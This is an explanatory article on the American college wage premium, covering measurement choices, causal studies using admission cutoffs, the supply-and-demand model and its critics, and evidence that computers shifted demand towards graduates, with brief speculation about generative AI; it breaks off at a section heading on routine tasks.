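# The education wage premium in advanced economies: why it rose, why it stalled and how AI could erode it

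## What the graduate premium is and how it is measured

The graduate premium is how much more workers with at least a bachelor's degree earn than workers without one. American economists call it the college wage premium. In the United States it widened steeply between about 1980 and 2000, then levelled off, and hourly pay records point to a fall between 2022 and 2026. Economists watch the premium because it behaves like a price: it tends to rise when employers want more graduates than universities produce, and to fall when graduates are plentiful. Generative AI, software that produces text, code and analysis on request, has raised the question of whether the premium will shrink, because it can do a good deal of the work for which employers pay graduates.

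### Computing the premium

Most American estimates start from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that asks households about schooling, work and pay. The economist then fits an equation to thousands of individual answers:

ln(pay) = *a* + *P* × degree + *b* × age + *c* × other traits + error

ln is the natural logarithm, and "degree" equals 1 for a graduate and 0 for anyone else. The coefficient *P* is the premium, the gap in average log pay between graduates and non-graduates who have the same age and other traits.

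Logarithms turn a ratio into a difference, which suits pay because people compare wages in proportions, but few readers can interpret the result at sight. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), put the American premium at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026. A log point is 0.01, so these gaps are 62.6 and 57.5 log points. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the gap and subtracting one gives the percentage premium, which was 87 percent in 2022 and 78 percent in 2026. If a non-graduate earns $20 an hour, a comparable graduate earns $37.40 at the first gap and $35.54 at the second. Graduate pay therefore fell 5 percent relative to non-graduate pay, and the premium fell by 5.1 log points, or nine percentage points. Log points and percentages nearly coincide for small gaps, but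 they are more than 20 points apart for the American premium, so quoting log points as percentages understates it.

### Whose pay, and which pay

The equation leaves several choices open. In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) compared full-time employees aged 25 to 64 who had exactly a bachelor's degree with those who had exactly a high school diploma. They regressed the log of weekly earnings (annual earnings divided by weeks worked) on the degree indicator, age and an indicator for nonwhite workers. For 2023 they found a gap of 71 percent after these adjustments and 75 percent in the raw data. The adjusted and raw series look alike over six decades, so they concluded that changes in the age and racial make-up of the workforce do not drive the main trends.

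Other sources measure the premium differently. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, used hourly pay and more controls in *College wage premium, by gender, 1973–2015*. The College Board's *Education Pays 2026* compares medians, which The College Investor reports before and after tax. Voronoi's *Charted* (2026) uses figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for people who work full time all year.

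| Source | Graduates counted | Pay compared | Year | Gap over high school graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali and colleagues | Bachelor's only | Weekly, raw | 2023 | 75% |
| Bengali and colleagues | Bachelor's only | Weekly, adjusted for age and race | 2023 | 71% |
| OECD data in Voronoi | Bachelor's only | Mean, before tax | 2023 | 65% |
| OECD data in Voronoi | Any degree, two-year degrees included | Mean, before tax | 2023 | 70% |
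| OECD data in Voronoi | Master's or doctorate | Mean, before tax | 2023 | 114% |
| College Board data in The College Investor | Bachelor's only | Median, before tax | 2024 | 62% |
| College Board data in The College Investor | Bachelor's only | Median, after tax | 2024 | 56% |
| EPI | Bachelor's only | Hourly, adjusted for experience, region, marital status and race | 2015 | 47–51%, men and women separately |

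Much of the spread in estimates comes from who counts as a graduate. People with master's degrees and doctorates earn far more than people with only a bachelor's, so including them gives a bigger premium. That premium can also grow simply because more graduates go on to a second degree. A comparison group of everyone without a degree includes high school dropouts, who lower its average pay, and people with some college, who raise it. The mix of education levels has shifted over the decades, so a narrow comparison is easier to interpret over time, but a broad one covers more of the workforce.

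The weekly pay gap usually exceeds the hourly one because graduates work longer weeks. The Harvard economist David Deming finds in *Why Do Wages Grow Faster for Educated Workers?* (2023) that employed four-year graduates average more than 40 hours a week between the ages of 34 and 56, while the weekly hours of people without a four-year degree peak at about 38. Hourly pay is harder to measure for salaried workers. As Ashworth and Ransom explain in *Has the College Wage Premium Continued to Rise?*, workers paid by the hour report their rate in American surveys, but economists have to divide salaried workers' earnings by their reported hours, which are often inaccurate. Deming cites a comparison with official records from Washington state, where 17 percent of workers worked exactly 40 hours a week, whereas 37 percent of respondents to the Current Population Survey say they do. Salaried workers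 who overstate their hours appear to earn less per hour than they do, and because many of them are graduates, the error lowers the measured hourly premium.

These choices can affect whether the premium appears to rise or fall, as well as its size. Using weekly pay, Bengali and colleagues found that the premium rose slightly after the pandemic. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, using hourly pay from the monthly survey, had found that pay grew fastest among less-educated workers over much the same period. Bengali and colleagues list the different pay measure first among the possible reasons for the conflict, along with different controls. Any claim about a recent change in the premium's direction therefore needs to specify the pay measure used.

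### The premium over a career

A single figure also hides how the gap changes with age. The standard tool for studying pay over a working life is the Mincer equation, which the American economist Jacob Mincer set out in 1974:

ln(pay) = *a* + *r* × years of schooling + *b* × experience + *c* × experience² + error

The coefficient *r* is roughly the percentage increase in pay associated with one more year of schooling. The squared term lets pay rise quickly for young workers and flatten later. Deming replaced years of schooling with a degree indicator and estimated a coefficient of 0.401 on the bachelor's degree, or about 10 percent for each of four years, which agrees with many earlier studies.

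Because the equation adds schooling and experience separately, it wrongly assumes that a degree raises pay by the same proportion at 25 and at 55. Deming tested this with the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which began in 1979 with people aged 14 to 22 and was still interviewing them in 2018. He found that the American premium grows from 27 percent at age 25 to 60 percent at age 55. (These appear to be log differences that Deming quotes as percentages; the actual percentages would be about 31 and 82.) An equation that lets the value of a degree change with experience fits far better. He estimates the premium at about 0.277 plus 0.0092 for each year of work, or 0.37 after ten years and 0.55 after thirty.

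Earlier studies missed much of this because they estimated work experience, usually as age minus years of schooling minus six. That formula assumes everyone has worked full time without a break. By age 40, it overstates the actual experience of high school graduates by 11.1 years, but that of four-year graduates by only 3.6.

Deming attributes the widening of the gap over a career to the kinds of jobs graduates enter. The share of graduates in professional occupations rises from 28 percent in the year before they finish their studies to 50 percent two years after. These jobs involve little routine work, and pay in them keeps rising as people learn. Real wages in such occupations are more than 20 percent higher after 15 years in the job, while in highly routine occupations they barely grow after the fourth year. Deming estimates that this early sorting explains at least half of the growth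 in the premium over a career. It is also a reason to be cautious about controlling for occupation when measuring the premium, since access to better jobs may be a large part of the benefit of a degree.

The shape of the curve also depends on the pay measure, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis notes in *How Does the College Premium Change over a Career?* (2026). One reason may be that, in Deming's data, graduates work fewer hours than others at the start of their careers and more from their late twenties on, so the gap in annual earnings should grow faster than the gap in hourly pay. The national average also depends on age, because a workforce with many new graduates will have a smaller average premium than an older one, even if both have the same premium at each age.

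### How much of the gap the degree causes

None of these figures measures how much a degree adds to a given person's pay, because some people who go to university would have earned more than those who don't even without a degree. Economists call this ability selection, although family money and connections can have the same effect. The College Board cautions that education does not account for all of the differences it reports.

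One way to address selection is to control for ability directly. The survey that Deming used includes scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, which measures verbal and mathematical skill. People with a bachelor's degree scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher than people with a high school diploma or less, a very large difference. Controlling for these scores reduced the estimated premium by only about a fifth. The test doesn't measure persistence, ambition or family connections, so the remaining premium surely still reflects some selection.

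A stronger design compares people who are alike in all these respects and differ only in whether a university admitted them. Zimmerman (2014), in *The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal Students*, found such a group in Florida. State rules set a minimum grade average, which was 3.0 for most applicants near the cutoff. Florida International University, a large public campus in Miami, calculated grade averages so generously that applicants who fell short there almost never qualified at another state university. An applicant with a 3.01 average had much the same talent and background as one with a 2.99, but a far better chance of admission. Zimmerman linked school and university records to payroll data for students who left high school between 1996 and 2002, and compared 6,542 applicants within 0.3 grade points of the cutoff.

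Being just above the admission cutoff raised the chance of admission by 23.4 percentage points and earnings 8 to 14 years after high school by $372 a quarter. That earnings gain has to come from the applicants whose admission depended on the cutoff, so Zimmerman divided it by the increase in the chance of admission. The result is $1,593 a quarter for each extra admission, or 22 percent of what applicants just below the cutoff earned. The gain per year of university was 11 percent, compared with 14 to 17 percent in ordinary Mincer regressions. On this evidence, selection explains part of the graduate earnings gap but not all of it.

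The estimate is imprecise, though, with a standard error of $604, and the gains differed surprisingly by sex, with men gaining $4,191 a quarter and women almost nothing. It also concerns weak students, whose average SAT score would have put them in the bottom quarter of college-bound Americans, and many of them would otherwise have gone to a two-year community college. The value of a degree could be quite different for a strong student, or when compared with not going to college at all.

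*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (Mountjoy 2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, using hundreds of test-score cutoffs at public universities in Texas. Students who just got in ended up earning 8 percent more than those who just missed. Mountjoy attributes most of the difference from the Florida result to how much education students gained. The Texas students gained only about one extra year of university, and about half of them would have gone to another four-year university anyway. Per year of university, the gains are similar, at 11 percent in Florida and 8 percent in Texas.

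The premium doesn't show whether a degree is a good investment, because it leaves out tuition and the pay that students give up while they study. In Texas, the students who got in earned less than those who missed out until about the sixth year after applying. Grants covered nearly all of the extra $4,600 in tuition for those who got in, but they borrowed $5,300 more. Mountjoy estimates that their cumulative gains exceeded their costs after eight years, and that the investment returned 26 percent a year to the student and 16 percent to society, which also pays for the teaching. With less grant aid, the student's return would be lower. A degree can therefore become a worse investment even if the premium doesn't change, and Bengali and colleagues think this has probably happened in the United States as college costs have risen.

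### Skill or signal

Even a clean causal estimate doesn't show why employers pay graduates more. According to human capital theory, university teaches people skills that make them more productive. According to signalling theory, employers cannot easily see who is clever, diligent and willing to follow instructions, and a degree is hard enough to get that it identifies such people, whether or not the courses taught them anything useful. Both theories predict that the same person will earn more with a degree than without one, so neither Zimmerman's cutoff nor Mountjoy's can distinguish between them.

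Advocates of signalling most often cite the sheepskin effect, the jump in pay from finishing a qualification, named after the material of old diplomas. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University and a prominent advocate of the signalling view, measured it on Econlib (2013) with the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. When he regressed log earnings on years of education alone, each year was associated with 11.3 percent higher earnings. Once he added a variable for the highest qualification, the figure fell to 2.4 percent for each year and was 25.6 percent for each step up in qualification. On his scale a bachelor's degree is two steps above a high school diploma, so roughly five-sixths of the earnings gap between them is associated with the qualifications and the rest with the four years of study. He argues in *The Present Value of a Sheepskin* (Bet On It) that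 signalling is the natural explanation, because the last year of a degree is unlikely to teach so much more than the others.

That argument is weaker than the numbers make it look. People who drop out differ from people who finish, often in qualities that employers value, and some leave because they were learning little. Caplan's regression also treats every step on the educational ladder as equally valuable, as he acknowledges.

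Deming's career profiles are evidence against a pure signalling explanation. A pure signal should lose value as an employer watches someone work, yet the premium grows for decades. A defender of signalling can reply that a credential has lasting effects because it gets people into professional jobs, where they keep learning. Deming describes college as a gateway to such jobs. In his model ability also matters, because quick learners take more schooling and then choose work that rewards quick learning. The premium probably reflects knowledge, ability and the credential together, but nobody has measured their shares well.

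AI's effect on the graduate premium depends on how much of the premium comes from knowledge, ability and the credential itself. UHERO, the University of Hawaii's economic research group, points out that AI mostly affects the information-rich tasks that graduates do. If employers pay mainly for codified knowledge, the kind that people can write down and teach, a tool that gives that knowledge to anyone lets non-graduates compete for the work, and the premium should shrink. If they pay for ability, the outcome depends on whether able people gain more from the tools than others do. If they pay for the credential, the premium could survive even if AI did all the work that the courses prepare people for, as long as employers still needed a way to sort applicants. It would be more at risk if students could earn degrees with AI-written coursework, or if cheap AI tests of applicants made the degree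 redundant.

Deming's findings suggest that AI could erode the premium slowly. Graduates earn much of it by learning in professional jobs, so if AI takes over the tasks on which beginners learn, new graduates' pay might hold up at first, but the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates at age 50 might close two or three decades later.

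## A century of American wage records and the supply and demand model

The American graduate premium was almost as high in 1914 as it was a century later, but it fell a long way in between. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz (2025) follows it from 1914 to 2023 by extending a series he built with Claudia Goldin. The premium narrowed through two world wars until about 1950, recovered in the 1950s and 1960s, and slipped in the 1970s, when unusually many new graduates entered the labour market. It rose steeply from 1980 to 2000 and more slowly until about 2015, then stayed flat through 2023.

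Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, put the college wage premium at 49 percent in 1979 and 96 percent in 2017 (0.400 and 0.674 in logs). The changes they report imply a premium of about 88 percent in 1914 and 63 percent in 1939. Their 2017 figure is higher than the 71 percent that Bengali and colleagues found for 2023, mainly because it includes people with postgraduate degrees as well as those with only a bachelor's. The two groups have fixed weights, so growth in the share of postgraduates cannot raise the average by itself. The rise after 1980 is just as striking without postgraduates. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* puts the gap over high school graduates at 39 percent in 1980 and 79 percent in 2000.

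Iowa's state census of 1915 was the first representative American survey to ask about both schooling and earnings, so the series uses one farm state to represent the whole country in 1914. The next data come from the national censuses, for 1939, 1949 and 1959, and annual data start only in 1963. The series may therefore miss large changes between those dates, although the steep fall in the premium during the 1940s is clear. In *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues (2025) used census data on men in their first ten years of work. They found that men with at least some college earned 62 percent more than those with none in 1940 but only 25 percent more in 1950. The gap was back up to 43 percent by 1960, was down to 37 percent in 1980 and reached 58 percent in 1990.

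### The slowdown in schooling

Americans stayed in school much longer over the same century, but most of the gain came among people born before 1951. Katz finds that average schooling at age 30 rose from 7.3 years for those born in 1876 to 13.2 years for those born in 1951. That is nearly 0.8 years a decade, so each generation had about two more years of schooling than its parents. The average rose by only 1.13 years between the 1951 and 1993 birth cohorts, or 0.27 years a decade, with almost no increase among people born between 1951 and 1966.

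Autor (2015) lists seven candidate explanations for the break in lecture notes for his MIT students, including the rising cost of college, falling returns to a degree and the Vietnam War, when young men could put off the draft by enrolling. Katz points out that growth in college access after 1980 also came increasingly from community colleges, for-profit colleges and less selective public universities, which have less money to spend on teaching.

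A change in schooling takes decades to work through the labour market, because most workers stay in it from one year to the next. After 1980, better-educated young people kept replacing less-educated retirees, so the relative supply of graduates continued to grow, but more slowly. Autor and colleagues estimate that it grew by 3.1 percent a year from 1939 to 1979 and 2.1 percent a year from 1979 to 2017.

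In the nineteenth century few young Americans could attend high school, and the pay of clerks, who usually had a high school education, pulled ahead of the pay of production workers. High schools spread quickly from about 1910. In *The Race between Education and Technology*, Goldin and Katz attribute much of the narrowing of pay gaps by education between 1915 and 1980 to this "high school movement", and much of the widening after 1980 to slower growth in the supply of graduates.

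### Deriving the model

The metaphor of a race between technology and education goes back to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen in 1974. New technology keeps raising employers' demand for educated workers, schools and universities keep producing more of them, and the premium rises or falls depending on whether demand or supply grows faster.

Suppose the whole economy makes a single output, *Q*, with graduate labour, *G*, and non-graduate labour, *N*:

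*Q* = [α(*aG*)^ρ + (1 − α)(*bN*)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *a* and *b* are the productivity of each kind of worker, and α reflects the share of the economy's work that goes to graduates. The number ρ sets how easily one kind of worker can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). They call the equation a constant elasticity of substitution function because σ is the same whatever the mix of workers.

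The next step is to assume that employers pay each kind of worker their marginal product, the extra output from one more hour of that kind of labour. Differentiating the function gives:

marginal product of graduates = *Q*^(1 − ρ) × α × *a*^ρ × *G*^(ρ − 1)

marginal product of non-graduates = *Q*^(1 − ρ) × (1 − α) × *b*^ρ × *N*^(ρ − 1)

Dividing one by the other cancels *Q*, and what remains is the ratio of graduate to non-graduate pay, *W*:

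*W* = [α/(1 − α)] × (*a*/*b*)^ρ × (*G*/*N*)^(ρ − 1)

Taking logarithms, and using σ in place of ρ, turns this into the equation that economists take to the data:

ln *W* = (1/σ) × [*D* − ln(*G*/*N*)]

*D* = σ ln[α/(1 − α)] + (σ − 1) ln(*a*/*b*)

The left-hand side is the premium in logs. *D* is the relative demand for graduates, and ln(*G*/*N*) is their relative supply. If both grow by 3 percent a year, the premium does not change. If supply growth slows to 2 percent while demand keeps growing at 3 percent, the premium rises by 1/σ log points a year.

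A higher σ weakens the effect of supply. A 3 percent increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers the premium by 2 log points when σ is 1.5, but by less than 1 when σ is 4. A rise in α always increases the demand for graduates, but a rise in their relative productivity (*a*/*b*) does so only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, a rise in their relative productivity reduces demand for them, because employers need fewer graduates for each non-graduate.

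In this model, skill-biased technological change is any increase in *D*. Because the model assumes that pay equals marginal product, it has no separate term for unions, minimum wages or government pay controls, and *D* also includes their effects.

### Katz and Murphy's estimates

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, estimated the equation. They sorted about 1.4 million workers from 25 annual rounds of the Current Population Survey into 320 groups by sex, schooling and years of experience. They gave each group a fixed weight so that changes in the make-up of the workforce would not affect average pay. To count people who had some college or had dropped out of high school, they measured how closely each group's wages had followed those of college graduates and high school graduates. They counted a worker with some college as 0.29 of a college graduate and 0.69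 of a high school graduate.

Supply and pay were now in hand, but nobody can observe demand. Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew along a straight line and fitted the equation by ordinary regression:

ln *W* = −0.709 × ln(*G*/*N*) + 0.033 × year + constant

The coefficient on supply is an estimate of −1/σ, so σ is 1/0.709, or 1.41. The coefficient on the year implies that growing demand alone would have raised the premium by 3.3 log points a year.

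Suppose relative supply grows by 5 percent a year. Supply then lowers the premium by 0.709 × 5 = 3.5 log points a year and demand raises it by 3.3, so the premium falls by about 2.5 log points in a decade. If supply grows by only 2.5 percent a year, it lowers the premium by 1.8 log points a year, and the premium rises by 1.5 a year, or 15 in a decade. Starting from the 1979 premium of 49 percent, ten years of 5 percent supply growth would leave the premium at 46 percent, while ten years of 2.5 percent growth would raise it to 74 percent. The premium stays constant when supply grows by about 4.7 percent a year. Actual growth over the 25 years averaged 4.5 percent, and the premium had almost no trend.

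The timing of changes in the premium also fits the model. The relative supply of college graduates grew more slowly than average from 1963 to 1971, faster from 1971 to 1979, and more slowly again in the 1980s. Their pay rose about 9 log points relative to that of high school graduates in the first period, fell about 11 in the second, and rose 12 between 1979 and 1987. Much of the last rise came from falling pay for high school graduates. Among men in their first five years of work, real weekly pay fell by nearly 20 log points (18 percent) for high school graduates and rose by 11 for college graduates.

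Still, the regression accounts for only about half of the variation in the premium, and it fits the years around 1980 especially poorly. Katz and Murphy said they were "somewhat skeptical" of an elasticity estimated from 25 observations, each closely related to the one before. Most other estimates have been somewhat higher. Autor and colleagues ran a similar regression on data from 1914 to 2017 and got a supply coefficient of −0.619, which implies a σ of 1.62. They put the usual range at 1 to 2.5. Fonseca and colleagues estimate about 2 and cite two recent studies that estimate about 4.

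### Why the premium rose first among the young

The swings were much larger for people early in their careers. Katz and Murphy found that college graduates with up to five years of experience earned 61 percent more than high school graduates in 1969, 44 percent more in 1979 and 82 percent more in 1987. The basic model cannot explain this, because it treats 25-year-old and 55-year-old graduates as the same kind of labour.

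Card and Lemieux (2001), in *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?*, dropped that assumption. They found that the gap between college and high school pay had doubled in 30 years for younger men and barely changed for older ones. In their version of the model, workers with the same education but different ages are imperfect substitutes: a firm cannot easily replace an experienced manager with a new recruit. The premium for an age group *j* then depends on the group's own supply as well as the national total. As Bengali and colleagues write it out:

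ln *W*ⱼ = constantⱼ + demand trend − (1/σ) × ln(*G*/*N*) − (1/σₐ) × [ln(*G*ⱼ/*N*ⱼ) − ln(*G*/*N*)]

The last bracket measures how far an age group's relative supply of graduates exceeds that of the whole workforce, and σₐ is the elasticity of substitution between age groups. If σₐ were 5, an age group whose relative supply was 20 log points above the national figure would have a premium 4 log points lower.

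For most of the twentieth century each new cohort had far more graduates than the ones before it, so young graduates were relatively plentiful, which held down their premium. The cohorts born in the early 1950s were the first to break this pattern. After they entered the labour market in the 1970s, young graduates gradually stopped being more plentiful than older ones, and their premium rose relative to older graduates'. The premium for older men changed little because they still belonged to cohorts in which the share of graduates had been climbing steadily.

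The premium among older workers should therefore rise later, as the affected cohorts age, and it did. Fonseca and colleagues found that among men with 30 to 39 years of experience, those with at least some college earned 57 percent more than those with none in 1990, 67 percent in 2000, 75 percent in 2010 and 90 percent in 2019. Part of that increase may come from a general rise in the demand for graduates.

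Card and Lemieux found comparable results in Britain and Canada, where the growth of schooling slowed at about the same time. An explanation peculiar to American institutions is therefore less likely. The similarity does less to rule out technology as the cause, since computers reached all three countries together and could have favoured young graduates. Katz and Murphy took an older explanation from the labour economist Richard Freeman: seniority rules and firm-specific skills shield established workers, so any change in the labour market hits new entrants first. The loss of factory jobs in the 1980s would then have hurt young high school graduates more than older ones, even if the supply of young graduates had not changed. The cohort account seems more complete than Freeman's because it also explains the late rise among older men.

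### How much slower supply explains

To separate the effects of supply and demand, Autor and colleagues compared 1939 to 1979 with 1979 to 2017. The premium fell by 2.2 log points a decade in the first period and rose by 7.2 a decade in the second, a swing of 9.4. Growth in relative supply also slowed by 9.4 log points a decade between the two periods. Dividing that by their elasticity of 1.62 gives 5.8 log points, or 62 percent of the swing. They attribute the other 38 percent to faster growth in demand. In slides for a 2025 talk, Katz updated the split to about three quarters supply and one quarter demand. The premium had hardly grown since 2017, so there was a smaller swing to explain.

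They also estimated how much rising returns to education had contributed to overall inequality in hourly wages. They recalculated the pay of workers in 1980 as if a year of schooling had raised pay by as much as it did in 2000, and measured how much wage inequality would have increased. They then did the reverse for workers in 2000 and averaged the two results. Rising returns to education account for 75 percent of the increase in inequality between 1980 and 2000, measured by the variance of log wages. The share is 38 percent for 2000 to 2017, and 33 percent in Katz's update for 2000 to 2023.

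Inequality grew at about the same pace in both periods, so something other than the graduate premium drove most of the increase after 2000. Autor and colleagues trace the larger part to growing inequality among graduates, which a model that only separates graduates from non-graduates cannot capture. Inequality among people without degrees hardly changed. A year of postgraduate study was associated with pay 6.7 log points higher in 1980 and 17.6 log points higher in 2017, while the return to a year of college rose from 7.7 to 14.1 and the return to a year of school stayed at about 6.

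### Demand as a residual

All of these results depend on demand, *D*, which nobody has measured. Economists calculate it from supply, pay and an assumed elasticity, σ, by rearranging the model's equation to *D* = ln(*G*/*N*) + σ ln *W*. Autor and colleagues used σ = 1.62. The table adds the same calculation for 1, the bottom of their usual range, and for 4, the recent high estimate.

| Period | Premium | Relative supply | Demand if σ = 1 | Demand if σ = 1.62 | Demand if σ = 4 |
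|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | −0.56 | 2.57 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 1939–1959 | −0.51 | 2.63 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1959–1979 | 0.07 | 3.51 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 1979–1999 | 1.19 | 2.28 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 1999–2017 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 1914–2017 | 0.04 | 2.60 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

*Growth in log points a year.*

The relative supply of graduates grew nearly fifteenfold over the century and the premium ended up about where it had started, so demand must have grown by roughly as much as supply. This conclusion hardly depends on the elasticity, and it is the most robust result in this literature. Without steady growth in demand, the increase in graduates would have wiped out the premium long ago.

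The estimated timing of demand growth depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 1, demand grew no faster after 1979 than in the previous 20 years, and slower supply growth explains the whole rise in the premium. If σ is 4, demand growth nearly doubled as computers spread through offices, and slower supply growth explains 25 percent of the rise, compared with the 62 percent that Autor and colleagues estimated. Katz and Murphy plotted demand for elasticities of 0.5, 1.41 and 4 and noted that many demand histories fit the same data. The regression yields a single history only because economists assume beforehand that demand follows a smooth trend.

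That assumption has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*, Francis (2026) reran the main regressions with data up to 2023 and objects that economists changed the demand trend whenever it stopped fitting. In the regression that Autor and colleagues use for their elasticity, rising demand adds 1.0 log point a year to the premium before 1959, 2.6 until 1992 and 1.7 after that. No theory predicted those dates, and the model's forecasts have still run too high since the 1990s. When Francis extended a version fitted to 1963–2005 back to 1914, it fit the earlier data badly. In Goldin and Katz's preferred version, he attributes about 15 percent of the variation in the premium to supply and about 80 percent to trends and breaks.

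Francis also objects that the apparent link between supply and pay may be a spurious regression, in which two series look closely related only because both drift over time. Using standard tests, he found no evidence of a stable long-run link between them. When he related each year's change in the premium to that year's change in supply, the coefficient was −0.049 with a standard error of 0.084, indistinguishable from zero.

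The criticism of the trend breaks is persuasive, so a close fit is weak evidence for the model. The other results are less damaging than they look. Francis concedes that his tests for a long-run link have little power with 61 observations. The theory concerns shifts over decades, while year-to-year changes in supply are small and survey error probably outweighs their effect. A small share of the variation does not mean a weak effect either, because supply and demand mostly cancelled each other out. Card and Lemieux's comparison across age groups also helps, since it does not depend on the shape of a national trend, but it best identifies the substitution between young and old graduates, not the elasticity that sets the national premium.

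Even with the right elasticity, the model would not show what moved demand, because it measures demand as a residual that includes anything other than the number of graduates that changes relative pay. In the 1940s that included strong unions and wartime wage controls, which Autor and colleagues allow for in some of their regressions. They acknowledge that weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage may account for some of the faster growth in measured demand after 1979. Recent claims based on this accounting have the same weakness. The 2026 abstract in Marginal Revolution, for example, infers a fall in relative demand since 2022 by the same subtraction.

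The residual may also reflect changes in worker quality. If the people who stopped at high school in 1987 were weaker, on average, than those who had done so in 1970, the premium would have risen without any change in the price of skill. Katz and Murphy checked this by following the same cohorts over time, since a cohort's make-up should stay roughly constant, and found that their premiums moved much like everyone else's. In Fonseca and colleagues' model, however, people keep learning at work, at rates that differ between cohorts, so quality can change within a cohort too. They conclude that the relative price of graduate skill has been remarkably stable since 1940 and that changes in workers' efficiency drove the premium. But they infer that efficiency from the shape of wage profiles, so their explanation also relies on a quantity that is not directly observed.

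Trade is easier to dismiss as a cause, at least for the period that Katz and Murphy studied. They estimated that imports and exports of manufactures raised the relative demand for male college graduates by a total of 0.6 to 1.5 percent from 1979 to 1985, when the relative supply of graduates was growing by more than that every year. Shifts of employment towards industries and occupations that use many graduates explained about a third of the growth in demand, and the rest took place within industries and occupations.

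That last finding is the best evidence in the wage records for the technology explanation. Autor and colleagues point out that industries and individual firms shifted towards employing graduates as graduates became more expensive. If weaker unions or a lower minimum wage had simply made non-graduates cheaper, firms should have hired more of them and fewer graduates. Case studies from banking to valve manufacturing link the shift to new computer equipment.

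## Studies of computers, tasks and wage-setting institutions

To test whether computers caused American firms to shift towards graduates, economists studied industries, firms and the tasks people do at work, rather than only national totals. If computers raised the demand for graduates, the industries that adopted computers fastest should have shifted furthest towards graduates, and the shift should have begun when the computers arrived.

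### Industries that bought computers

The graduate share of employment can rise because graduate-heavy industries grow, or because each industry employs a larger share of graduates. Suppose half of all workers are in law firms, where 60 percent have degrees, and half are in factories, where 10 percent do, so 35 percent of the workforce are graduates. If law firms grow to 60 percent of employment, the graduate share rises to 40 percent. It also rises to 40 percent if both industries stay the same size and each raises its graduate share by five percentage points. Changes in trade or consumer demand mostly alter the size of industries, whereas a new technology alters hiring within them.

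Berman, Bound and Griliches (1993), in *Changes in the Demand for Skilled Labor within U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, found that demand for skilled workers in American factories grew mainly because of changes within industries. The growth was stronger where firms invested more in computers and in research and development. Factory surveys don't record schooling, so they counted nonproduction workers, such as managers, engineers and clerks, as skilled.

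Autor, Katz and Krueger, in *Computing Inequality* (1998), did the same for the whole economy, with data on actual schooling in 140 industries.

| Period | Growth in graduate share of employment | From graduate-heavy industries growing | From changes inside industries | Inside industries, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 27% |
| 1970–1980 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 79% |
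| 1980–1990 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 79% |
| 1990–1996 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 87% |

*Growth in percentage points a year.*

In the 1960s the growth came mostly from the expansion of education and public administration. From the 1970s on, most of it came from industries changing whom they hired. (The figures for the 1990s are the shakiest, because the government survey changed its question about schooling in 1992.)

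The change coincided with the spread of computers. The share of American workers using a computer keyboard at work rose from a quarter in 1984 to nearly half in 1993, when it was 70 percent among graduates and 35 percent among people with only a high school diploma. Use was common in legal services and advertising but rare in logging, taxi firms and bowling alleys. Across 191 industries, Autor, Katz and Krueger found that each 10-percentage-point rise in computer use between 1984 and 1993 was associated with the graduate share of employment growing 0.15 points a year faster and the share with only a high school diploma falling 0.30 points a year faster. Their equation implies that in an industry with no growth in computer use, the graduate share would have risen only 0.03 points a year, compared with the actual average of 0.36.

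Read literally, that would make computers responsible for nearly all of the increase, but the industries that computerised fastest after 1984 were already moving towards graduates before desktop computers existed. For each 10 points of later growth in computer use, graduates' share of an industry's pay rose by an extra 0.07 points a year in the 1960s, 0.13 in the 1970s, 0.15 in the 1980s and 0.29 from 1990 to 1996. About half of the link in the 1980s could therefore reflect characteristics those industries had before they computerised. But the link strengthened as computers spread, which a fixed trait of the industries would not explain.

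Causation could also run the other way, with firms hiring graduates for other reasons and then buying them computers. As a partial check, Autor, Katz and Krueger found that computer investment in the five years before each decade predicted how fast graduates' share of pay grew during that decade. They still doubted that their correlations were purely causal. They also cited Doms, Dunne and Troske (1997), who found that manufacturing plants with better-educated workers were more likely to install automated machinery but rarely raised their skill level afterwards. In the same plants, however, computer investment went together with a rising skill level.

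### A test from Norway

*The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) studies a public programme that extended broadband access points across Norway. Because funds were limited, some places got access earlier than others. A firm chooses whether to subscribe, but it has little say over when the network reaches its town. The economists could therefore use differences in the timing of access to separate the effect of broadband from the traits of firms that are keen to adopt it.

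"The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet" (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) found that broadband improved the labour market outcomes and productivity of skilled workers in Norway and worsened those of unskilled workers. It also found suggestive evidence that this happened because broadband helped skilled workers with abstract tasks and replaced unskilled workers in routine ones. This is the best evidence that an information technology caused a shift in demand towards the educated. But the study covers one technology in a small country with strong wage bargaining, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much computers changed American pay in the 1980s.

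### Routine and nonroutine tasks

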